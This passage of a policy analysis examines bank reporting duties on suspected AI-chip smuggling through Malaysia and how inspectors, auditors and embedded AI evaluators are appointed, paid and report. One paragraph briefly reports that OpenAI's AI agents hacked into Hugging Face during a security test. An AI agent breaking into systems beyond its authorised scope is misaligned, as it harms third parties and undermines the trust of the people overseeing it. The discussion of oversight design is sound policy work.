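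The loan officer in Johor can therefore ask who owns the Hong Kong firm. The bank may return the fee, decline the loan and tell the borrower that it is doing so because of suspicious activity, but it must not say that it has reported the borrower to the Treasury. FinCEN accepts that disclosing the underlying facts does not breach this ban just because a borrower who knows the rules could infer a report from them.

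The law allows the bank to give the borrower its reasons before it calls BIS, so the ban is narrower than it sounds. Because those reasons could help a smuggler disguise the next payment, the bank would do better to call BIS first.

The clarification may be more useful when the bank talks to other parties to the deal. Tipping-off rules do not prevent the bank from asking the escrow agent who paid the deposit, or from mentioning that a particular Hong Kong firm paid the arrangement fee. The bank and the agent could discover in one call that the same undisclosed firm made both payments. Their contracts might still forbid the call, so the loan agreement and the escrow agreement should each permit it.

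Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also gives financial institutions a safe harbour for sharing information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026) reports that FinCEN encouraged wider use of the provision in June, including against sanctions evasion. An independent escrow company not covered by FinCEN's programme rules generally can't take part. A bank in Hong Kong can't either, although Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* notes that FinCEN issued guidance on cross-border sharing and SAR confidentiality in September 2025.

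### The safe harbour and the older duty of confidence

A borrower that loses its financing might sue the bank for breach of confidence or defamation. The Bank Secrecy Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Compliance, exemptions, and summons authority*, protects a financial institution and its staff from private claims for reporting a possible violation to a government agency or for not telling the customer about the report. This safe harbour covers both voluntary and compulsory reports, so the bank can write to BIS directly as well as file with FinCEN.

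Courts disagree on whether the bank must act in good faith to receive this protection. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the federal appeals court in Atlanta required a good-faith suspicion that someone may have broken the law. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the federal appeals court in New York held that the statute contains no such condition. The bank in this example should satisfy either court, since its suspicion rests on an unexplained payer and a refusal to answer a reasonable question.

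The safe harbour does not protect the bank from government enforcement. If the bank reports its suspicion on 8 June and still advances the $48 million on 15 June, a prosecutor can charge it with financing an illegal export. The safe harbour also does not cover how the bank treats the customer after reporting. The borrower could sue if the bank refuses to pay out a loan it promised, so the bank needs a clause in the loan agreement that lets it withhold the money.

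Without a statute, a bank would have to rely on judge-made exceptions to its duty of confidence. The leading English case is *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924). Tournier had fallen behind on repaying a small overdraft, and his branch manager telephoned his employer to find out where he lived. During the call the manager revealed that the account was overdrawn and that he suspected Tournier of betting. The employer did not renew Tournier's job. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, holding that a bank impliedly promises to keep its customers' affairs confidential. Lord Justice Bankes allowed four exceptions:

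- the law compels disclosure
- the bank has a duty to the public to disclose
- the bank's own interests require disclosure
- the customer agrees, expressly or by implication.

A statutory reporting duty overrides the promise through the first exception, so the bank need not decide whether the public interest outweighs the customer's privacy. A bank relying on the second exception would have to guess how serious a suspected diversion must be, and would learn whether it was right only if the customer sued. The third would help a lender that needed to ask about missing collateral. The fourth is the easiest to arrange in advance, by having the borrower agree that the bank may share evidence of diversion with BIS, the manufacturer and the escrow agent.

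The closest federal law in the United States is the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which limits what banks may give the federal government. It protects individuals and small partnerships, so the Malaysian company could not rely on it. Mondaq's *OCC Issues Bulletins on Customer Financial Record Protections and Politicized Debanking* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reminded banks that voluntary SARs on customers the Act does protect must rest on concrete suspicious activity. A director's Chinese name would not be enough to justify such a report.

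### How export controls entered the system

BIS started asking banks for help with export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* (2022) describes the first joint alert, of 28 June 2022, in which FinCEN and BIS asked banks to watch for evasion of the controls on Russia and Belarus. The two agencies issued a supplement in May 2023. Banks that suspected this kind of evasion put the term FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS in their reports so that investigators could find the reports by searching for it.

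In November 2023 the two agencies extended the system to the rest of the world with a joint notice, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023). This introduced a second search term, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, which the bank in the Johor example should put in both the form's note to FinCEN and the narrative. The notice lists warning signs such as a customer who will not identify a company's owners, payments from a likely transshipment point, and a buyer who pays well above the market price. The agencies caution that no single sign necessarily indicates wrongdoing.

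FinCEN does not appear to have issued a public notice on AI chips. In June 2026, its *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* page listed alerts on subjects from Iranian oil to human trafficking at the football World Cup, but none on chip smuggling. ABA Banking Journal reports a later alert on Iran's aviation sector. FinCEN also sends banks non-public advisories, so it may have warned some privately.

The 2023 notice partly fills the gap, because it lists AI chips and graphics processing units (the type of chip Nvidia sells) among the technologies that banks should scrutinise. But it covers every kind of controlled product, so a search for its term finds reports on aircraft parts as well as servers. It also doesn't explain how to tell a real data centre from a fake one. For that, a bank has to consult BIS's May 2025 guidance, which includes questions about power, cooling and floor space. FinCEN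 could issue a short notice with those questions and a separate search term at very little cost.

### What 333 reports about Russia showed

The best public evidence on how banks responded to these alerts concerns Russia. In September 2023 FinCEN published an analysis of 333 reports, covering almost $1 billion in suspected evasion of export controls. Companies in third countries appeared to be buying American goods, especially electronics, for users in Russia. The pattern resembles the alleged chip routes through Malaysia and Singapore. The reports suggest that banks can recognise such a pattern from payments and trade documents once an agency describes it.

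The $1 billion is the total value of transactions that banks reported as suspicious, not the amount of evasion the reports stopped. Some of the transactions may have been lawful, and some payments may have cleared before the bank reported them. The average is about $3 million a report, but a few very large cases could account for much of the total. To establish whether the alerts worked, FinCEN would have to show how many reports led to a seizure, a prosecution or a refused shipment, and how many of those cases investigators would have found anyway.

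A rise in the figure would also be hard to interpret. Banks might report $2 billion the following year because smuggling had doubled, because they had become better at noticing it, or because nervous compliance departments had started reporting ordinary trade. The alerts told banks which patterns to look for, so it is not surprising that those patterns turned up in the reports. Smugglers who used other methods would be missing from the 333 reports.

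### Lending can itself be a violation

Reporting does not entitle the bank to go ahead with the loan. General Prohibition 10, which bans knowingly servicing an unlawful export, applies separately, even to banks with no duty to file SARs. Abdelhady, in *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions*, quotes the principle that "the law follows the goods", so a lender in Singapore can violate the prohibition if the servers are subject to US rules. A parallel BIS provision also covers negotiations to facilitate the forbidden activities, so a loan officer could be at risk before the bank pays out any money.

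The reporting duty starts at a lower level of suspicion than the prohibition. On the earlier invented figures, the unexplained payer alone implies about a 20% chance of diversion, which may well require a report but probably doesn't amount to knowledge. If the bank also learns of another independent flag, such as the missing power supply, the chance rises to about 86%, and the bank should both report and refuse to lend.

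A bank can comply with either rule while breaking the other. If it reports at 86% and lends anyway, it meets its reporting duty but probably violates General Prohibition 10. If it rejects the application without reporting it, it avoids financing the export but breaks the reporting rule.

Winston & Strawn's *FinCEN and BIS Expand SAR Guidance for Export Control Evasion* observes that many banks do not regularly deal with BIS. In October 2024, BIS issued its first formal public guidance for financial institutions on avoiding liability under General Prohibition 10. According to Crowell & Moring's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations* (2024), BIS recommends that banks check new customers against its lists of restricted parties, and check them again later if the risk warrants it. It also recommends that banks screen cross-border payments, and others likely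 to involve exports, against a smaller set of lists before letting them through.

BIS says banks should review payments for other red flags afterwards rather than while a payment is in progress, because it accepts that they seldom know enough about the goods to judge a transaction on the spot. If a bank can't resolve a red flag, it should avoid future transactions with the same parties. Crowell & Moring explains that BIS may treat an unresolved flag as knowledge of a later violation. BIS considers some flags especially likely to have this effect, including a refusal to disclose who owns a company.

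In the Johor deal, this makes advancing the $48 million loan much riskier for the bank than accepting the $480,000 arrangement fee. The bank could innocently accept the fee on 1 June and notice the problem only afterwards. By the time it has to advance the loan, it has asked a question and been refused an answer. BIS's guidance is not a statute, and a court might decide that one refusal does not amount to knowledge, but a bank that went ahead would be relying on that argument after paying out $48 million.

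After a bank files a SAR, BIS may give it information showing that a customer has broken the rules or is about to. That information gives the bank knowledge, and BIS then expects it to prevent further violations. This gives BIS a quick way to stop a loan, because a bank that has been told of a smuggling plan cannot later claim it was unsure.

### What happens to the account

Neither the SAR rule nor BIS's guidance automatically requires the bank to close a customer's account. If the Hong Kong firm is a genuine investor, the bank can keep the borrower as a customer and update its file. If the bank can't determine whether the firm is genuine, the safest course under General Prohibition 10 is to withhold the loan and stop accepting payments connected with the servers, without restricting unrelated accounts such as the payroll account.

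Investigators sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep an account open so that they can watch where the money goes. US law protects a bank that complies from liability under the Bank Secrecy Act, but not from liability under export-control law. A bank that receives such a request about a chip buyer's account should therefore ask BIS to confirm in writing which transactions the bank may process.

Banks also face political pressure not to drop customers too readily. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OCC reviewed the nine largest national banks and found that all nine had policies that could have limited services because of customers' beliefs, affiliations or lawful business activities. The OCC objected in particular to vague concerns about reputation. A bank that drops the Johor company should be able to cite the undisclosed payer and the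 unanswered question, rather than a general dislike of data centres in Malaysia.

An outstanding loan is harder to end than a current account. If the bank has already advanced the $48 million, it can demand early repayment only if the borrower has broken the loan agreement. The agreement should therefore count a false statement about ownership, or moving the servers without permission, as a default. It should also provide for regular inspections by the bank, so that sending an inspector does not reveal that the bank has filed a report.

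### What different lenders can see

How much a bank notices depends largely on its role. A payment bank moves money for the buyer or seller and may know about the goods only from a few words in the payment message. A trade-finance bank pays the seller, or guarantees payment, when it receives documents such as an invoice and a transport record. FinCEN and BIS note that such a bank may also hold export papers, contracts and end-use certificates, in which the buyer states how it will use the goods. The bank can compare the payer, the buyer and the destination before the money moves, but it does not inspect the servers.

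A lender that takes chips as collateral follows the deal for longer and in more detail, because it will need to find and sell the machines if the borrower defaults. It usually wants their serial numbers and location, and it may require rental income to pass through an account it controls. In the Johor deal, the bank would see from such an account who is paying for the computing power.

| Financier | What it can see | What it may miss | SAR duty in the US |
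|---|---|---|---|
| Payment bank | Payer, recipient, sum and countries | The goods, their destination and their user | Yes |
| Trade-finance bank | Payment details, invoices, transport papers and end-use certificates | False documents and any movement after delivery | Yes |
| Bank secured on chips | Owners, serial numbers, inspections and sometimes rental income | Hidden owners and what customers do with the computing power | Yes |
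| Private credit fund secured on chips | Much the same as the bank | Much the same as the bank | Usually no |

The secured lender's interests do not always match BIS's. The lender will object if the borrower sends the servers to Shanghai without repaying the loan, but may not if the borrower sells them and repays it. At Epoch AI's estimated resale prices, the $60 million worth of servers could sell for $90 million to $120 million in China, enough to repay the $48 million early and leave a large profit. Once repaid, the lender might ask no questions. An early repayment from an unfamiliar company should therefore prompt a check on where the servers are, even though it removes the lender's own risk.

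Renting the servers to a prohibited Chinese customer threatens the lender even less, since the machines stay in Johor and the rent pays the loan. A lender guided only by its financial interest would notice if its collateral disappeared but could easily miss this kind of diversion.

If the servers have already been diverted, the lender may be unable to recover its money by selling them. General Prohibition 10 covers selling and disposing of goods as well as financing them, so a lender that found the servers in Shanghai and auctioned them there without BIS's permission could itself violate the prohibition. This gives lenders a strong commercial reason to check for diversion early.

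Many loans secured on chips come from lenders that are not banks. In 2023, CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips from a group led by two investment firms, Magnetar and Blackstone. FinCEN's 2025 answers list the businesses with SAR duties. The list includes casinos, insurers and mutual funds, but has no general category for private credit funds. It also includes "loan or finance companies", whose duty to report is set out in eCFR's *Reports by loan or finance companies of suspicious transactions*. However, FinCEN defines these as residential mortgage lenders and brokers, not funds that lend against chips.

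Some of these funds' managers may later have to file SARs. FinCEN has adopted a rule requiring this of registered investment advisers and certain advisers exempt from full registration, but has delayed it until 1 January 2028. Until then, a borrower that expects awkward questions has a reason to prefer a private fund to a bank, because the fund can usually decline the loan without telling anyone.

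A fund that wants to report may still have some protection. The Bank Secrecy Act's list of financial institutions is broader than the definition in FinCEN's rules and includes loan and finance companies, not only mortgage companies. FinCEN and BIS confirm that any institution on the statutory list may report voluntarily under the safe harbour. A fund would have to establish that it fits a category on the list, ideally before it finds anything suspicious.

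FinCEN could close most of this gap by extending its definition of a loan or finance company to businesses that lend against controlled chips above a certain value. These lenders would have to report only when they had reason to suspect a crime, which would avoid the problem that defeated FinCEN's house-sale rule in Texas, which treated an entire category of purchases as suspicious. They would need to hire or train people to handle the reports, but a lender that inspects $48 million of servers has already done much of the work involved.

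## Monitors: who appoints them, who pays them and to whom they report

The lender in Johor would learn more from an inspector it hired itself than from one the buyer hired. Either inspector might count 140 servers where the contract promises 200. The lender pays its inspector to find such shortfalls, but the buyer's inspector would have to give bad news to the client that pays it and might hire it again.

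The table shows who chooses the main monitors in AI deals, who pays them and who receives their findings. It also separates duties that apply now, duties that start later and promises.

| Monitor | Chosen by | Paid by | Findings go to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's own inspector | Seller | Seller | Seller | Contract or company policy |
| Laboratory testing chips for China | Exporter, though BIS can disqualify it | Probably the exporter | Exporter, which files the certificate with BIS | In force since January 2026 |
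| ZTE's compliance coordinators | BIS | ZTE | BIS | Ten-year settlement of 2018 |
| Auditor under Illinois's SB 315 | AI developer | Probably the developer | Developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | Audits start in 2028 |
| Auditor under California's AB 1405 | Usually the company it audits | Usually the company it audits | The company it audits | Applies from 2029 |
| Evaluator embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or the evaluator | Anthropic and, for some evaluators, the public | Promise, now partly under way |
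| Auditor under the White House accord | AI company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | Promise |

Only ZTE's coordinators report directly to an authority. The other monitors in the table report to a company, which may or may not pass on their findings.

### Inspectors who work for the seller

A manufacturer that sends its own employees to inspect a data centre has good reason to want the truth, because it could lose its licence or be fined if its servers are found in Shanghai. But the employees who visit may have other interests. For example, local sales staff often do Nvidia's checks, and they would lose future orders if they reported missing servers.

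If the seller's inspector finds 60 servers missing, the seller may have to stop servicing the deal but has no duty to tell the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS encourages companies to disclose their own violations and reduces penalties for those that do. This policy gives a seller little reason to report a buyer that deceived it if the seller thinks it has done nothing wrong.

A seller can protect itself against an ambitious salesman at little expense by having its compliance department choose the inspector and receive the results directly. This would not protect it against a dishonest senior manager.

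### The laboratories that test chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires outside testing when it licenses certain advanced chips for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below two performance limits, such as Nvidia's H200. One condition is that a laboratory reviews every shipment before it leaves the United States.

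The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and must not be controlled by a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. It may have no financial stake in any party to the sale, apart from its fee. The rule doesn't specify who pays the fee, but presumably the exporter does, since it chooses the laboratory and needs the result.

The laboratory checks the chips' processing power, their memory, and how fast they exchange data with other chips. It then gives the exporter a certificate confirming that the figures in the licence application are accurate, and the exporter files the certificate with BIS before shipping.

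The rule doesn't require the laboratory to tell BIS if the chips fail. The exporter couldn't lawfully ship them under the licence without a certificate, but it could try a second laboratory, and BIS might see only the passing result. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which should discourage careless testing, but BIS would first have to learn of the carelessness. Requiring the laboratory to send every result, pass or fail, to BIS and the exporter at the same time would close this gap at almost no cost.

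The laboratory may test a sample of the chips, as long as it picks the sample itself. If one chip in 20 were over the limit, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). If one in 100 were, that would happen about 61% of the time. Sampling should therefore catch an exporter that misdescribes a whole product, but could easily miss one that hides a few stronger chips among many weaker ones.

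Even a perfect test would reveal little about diversion. The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says the testing verifies "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical specifications. Chips that pass in Texas could still go to a missile designer in Chengdu, and the laboratory would have no reason to suspect it.

### ZTE's coordinators

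The 2018 settlement with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, gave BIS much more control over a monitor. In 2017, ZTE had pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. It also told BIS that it was disciplining the employees involved. When BIS asked for proof in early 2018, ZTE admitted that it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. In April, BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations.

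To get the ban lifted, ZTE agreed in June to pay another $1 billion and to put a further $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. It also had to replace its board and senior managers and pay for a team of compliance coordinators for ten years. BIS chose the coordinators, who answer to BIS and monitor ZTE's compliance with export law in real time.

ZTE's payments to the coordinators shouldn't give it much influence over them, because BIS chose them and receives their findings. A monitor paid by the company it watches can apparently still be reasonably independent if the company has no say in who is appointed.

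But a monitor may still miss things. ZTE already had a court-appointed monitor under its 2017 plea when it repeated the false assurances to BIS in July 2017. The false assurances came to light because BIS asked for the documents. BIS doesn't publish the coordinators' reports, so outsiders can't judge how much the coordinators have found since.

BIS could impose these terms because it had already caught ZTE and ZTE could not survive without American parts. A four-month-old company in Johor would have much less to lose. If it were a front for smugglers, its owners could abandon it and register another. BIS would therefore need to set the inspection terms in the licence, before the servers ship.

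### What AI auditors must tell the state

Auditors of AI developers check how a company tests and guards its models, so they are more likely to find that it ignored signs of misuse than that its servers are missing.

SB 315 in Illinois is the first American law to require such audits. It covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with SB 315. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer may impose confidentiality protocols.

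Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports to the developer and sends nothing to the state. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) says the authorities' copy is also redacted, and that the developer may remove what it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same procedure, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the law as requiring the developer to send the authorities a copy only if they ask for it.

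The developer is also responsible for reporting a "critical safety incident". It must do so within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

Suppose an auditor discovers in March that a developer concealed such an incident the previous autumn. The auditor delivers its report in June, and the developer sends a redacted copy to the state in July. Until then, the developer would still be breaking the law by concealing the incident. The auditor may be free to report it sooner through the channel the law creates for members of the public, unless its confidentiality agreement forbids this, but it has no duty to do so.

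California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Under one of them, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must register with a state agency from 2029. The auditor must give the company a report on the results, the problems it found, possible remedies, and anything within the audit's scope that it could not examine. The law does not require the auditor to send these findings to the state. The auditor must keep its evidence for at least ten years.

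Under AB 1405, an audit firm may not stop its employees from telling the attorney general that the firm has broken the auditing rules. This protection doesn't cover employees who report that the client has broken the law, although that is usually the more important disclosure. The legislature also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit, while the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit.

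The other law, SB 813, requires the same agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. It doesn't have to report what it found at any company. An earlier version would have required it to assess whether existing safeguards were adequate, but the legislature removed this requirement. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. The organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee must not depend on the result.

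All three laws should improve audits, and the records they require could later help an investigator. But an auditor could comply fully with any of them without telling an authority that a developer had let a customer design a weapon.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies have also promised outside scrutiny that no law requires. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught that incident, because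 the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is paid to evaluate models and wants to do this work, but its argument is good.

By October, Anthropic had begun to keep its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that the team has six people and uses company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

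Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has this level of access while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access Altman promised.

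The right to publish matters a lot because an authority can read a published report. But neither METR nor Anthropic has promised to warn any authority privately. Publication is also a poor way to deal with ongoing misuse, since the customer can read the report too. METR would be unlikely to discover such misuse directly anyway, because Anthropic does not let it see customer data. It might still learn that Anthropic's staff had noticed a dangerous customer and done nothing, if the internal records it can see showed this.

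Monitors' funding varies. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic directly funds the work of Accenture, a consulting firm, and has discussed arrangements in which non-profits use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would seem to exclude Accenture.

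A monitor that refuses a fee can still depend on the company it investigates. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to a news summary on a California State Senate page. The investigation would have been difficult to run if OpenAI had charged for the models or refused to provide them.

President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The outside auditor reports to that committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes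 no single method of testing. The accord doesn't require the committee to tell the government anything.

Nvidia signed the accord, but the controls concern what models can do, not where chips go. An inspector who found dummy servers at one of Nvidia's customers would have no new duty to report them.

### Management first, then the regulator

American securities law has a more developed procedure for auditors who find something illegal. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies to auditors of public companies and works in stages.

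1. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act works out whether one has probably occurred. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, it tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows.
2. If the act materially affects the accounts, senior managers fail to put it right, and the auditor expects this to force it to qualify its opinion or resign, it reports to the full board.
3. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
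4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day. Resigning doesn't release it from this duty.

The statute also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in such a report.

Most companies would rather correct a problem than have the SEC learn of it, so the threat of a report to the SEC should make the earlier stages work better. The US Government Accountability Office (2003) counted only 29 such reports under section 10A in more than seven years, when thousands of companies had to have audits. We can't tell from this count whether companies corrected problems to avoid a report or, more worryingly, whether auditors found it easy to conclude that management had done enough or that the amount wasn't material.

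The final stages of section 10A could apply to chip inspections almost unchanged. The inspector in Johor would tell the manufacturer's compliance department that 60 servers were missing. If the manufacturer did not show within one business day that it had notified BIS, the inspector would have to notify BIS by the end of the next business day. The warning should go to the seller's management rather than the buyer's, because the buyer could use the day to move the remaining servers.

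The early stages of section 10A suit chips less well. They have no fixed deadline, and chips, unlike a false figure in the accounts, may be gone by next month. They also assume somebody senior is honest, so a chip inspector should be free to go straight to BIS when it suspects management.

### Inspectors who report to a board of states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the country it inspects doesn't decide whether a breach is reported. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the country to remedy it and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

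The agency employs the inspectors and its member states pay for them together, so no country can reward an inspector for a clean report by hiring them again the next year. But a country has some say in who comes, because the agency consults it before designating inspectors, and the country can object to individuals.

IAEA inspectors have to report what they find, but the Board decides what the findings mean, and its members also have alliances and trade to consider. The director general described Iran's undeclared nuclear work to the Board in detail in November 2003. The Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and reported it to the Security Council only in February 2006. Part of that delay gave diplomats time to negotiate, which may have been worthwhile, but a two-year delay after a chip dealer was found out would give the dealer time to finish diverting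 the chips.

The useful part of the IAEA's design for chips is that it separates finding facts from deciding what to do about them. An inspector who must report every discrepancy doesn't have to decide whether it proves smuggling, and the buyer has less reason to blame the inspector for a report the rules required. As a single agency, BIS could also decide much faster than a board of states.

### The Gujarat experiment

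*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) is a direct test of who should appoint and pay monitors, whereas most arguments on the question rest on examples. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the report went to the state's pollution regulator.

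The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
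- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down whatever figure would let the plant pass.

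The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit it had exceeded. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that the researchers had assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the firms' incentives rather than from better auditors.

By the end of the experiment, emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Plant owners apparently came to believe that the regulator might act because the reports were more honest.

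The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks had the largest effect. But it does show that a duty to report can leave a regulator misinformed. Both systems required reports to the regulator, and under the old one those reports mostly gave false reassurance.

### What would carry over to a chip inspection

The same conflict of interest arises when a buyer in Johor chooses its own inspector, because it can look for one that counts boxes and asks few questions. BIS could instead keep a list of qualified inspectors, draw one at random for each large deal, and pay the inspector from a charge on sellers. If an inspection cost $50,000, it would add less than 0.1% to the price of a $60 million deal.

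Back-checks should also work, even if they are infrequent. If BIS rechecked one inspection in five at random, and a recheck always exposed a false certificate, an inspector that signed five false certificates would have about a one-in-three chance of escaping detection (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

That assumption is less safe for servers than for chimneys. A factory can't easily move between visits, and it usually pollutes in much the same way from week to week. A buyer can move servers out of Johor the night after an inspection. If the engineers doing the back-check find them gone a month later, they can't tell whether the first inspector lied or the buyer moved the servers afterwards. The back-check would have to follow within a day or two, or the first inspector would have to leave evidence that someone else can verify, such as a record of each machine's response to a test.

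Smugglers also have far more money at stake than the plants in Gujarat, which were mostly trying to avoid the cost of cleaner equipment. A smuggler who stands to make $30 million to $60 million from one deal could offer a randomly chosen inspector $1 million and still keep almost all of the profit. BIS could make bribery harder by naming the inspector only shortly before the visit and by sending two people from different firms.

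Random assignment needs a reasonably large pool of inspectors. Only a handful of firms may know how to test AI servers and be able to send staff to Malaysia at short notice. If BIS has only three firms on its list, a buyer can win favor with all of them.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator had legal power over both the plants and the auditors. BIS can't enforce an inspection in Johor, so a buyer there could refuse to let the inspector in. A licence condition that treats refusal as a breach would help, but it wouldn't let BIS recover servers that had already arrived.

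### The monitor's dilemma

A monitor needs the inspected party to open the door, and a report may mean that the door stays shut next time. For a commercial inspector the problem is mostly money. Suppose an inspector makes $40,000 a year in profit from a data-centre company and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. Reporting the company to BIS would cost the inspector $200,000. If there is a 20% chance that someone will discover its silence, a penalty makes reporting the better choice only if

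0.20 × penalty > $200,000

so the penalty has to exceed $1 million. If BIS assigns and pays inspectors, the company can't take its business away. The inspector then loses little by reporting, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

Monitors also depend on the inspected party for access, even when it doesn't pay them. The IAEA charges Iran no inspection fee, but after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran stopped applying the agreement that had given inspectors wider access. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, including about a third of the agency's most experienced group of inspectors for the country. The Board was probably right to report Iran in 2006, but the inspectors knew less about Iran's nuclear programme afterwards.

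Evaluators of AI companies are in a weaker position than the IAEA because they have no treaty. The companies choose them and could decline to renew their access after a damaging report. On 5 October, three weeks after promising evaluators independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which could leave the evaluator unsure whether it may warn an authority.

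Employees, too, can become afraid to speak openly. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two men's account will be more careful about what they tell evaluators such as METR or Apollo.

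The dilemma is therefore much worse for evaluators than for chip inspectors. Inspectors in Johor need a key, a list of serial numbers and enough electricity to switch the machines on. They don't need the buyer's staff to confide in them, so they would lose little useful information under a strict duty to report missing servers. Evaluators, however, learn a lot from engineers who admit that a safeguard failed or that a manager overruled them. If evaluators had to report every such admission to an authority, engineers would soon stop making them.

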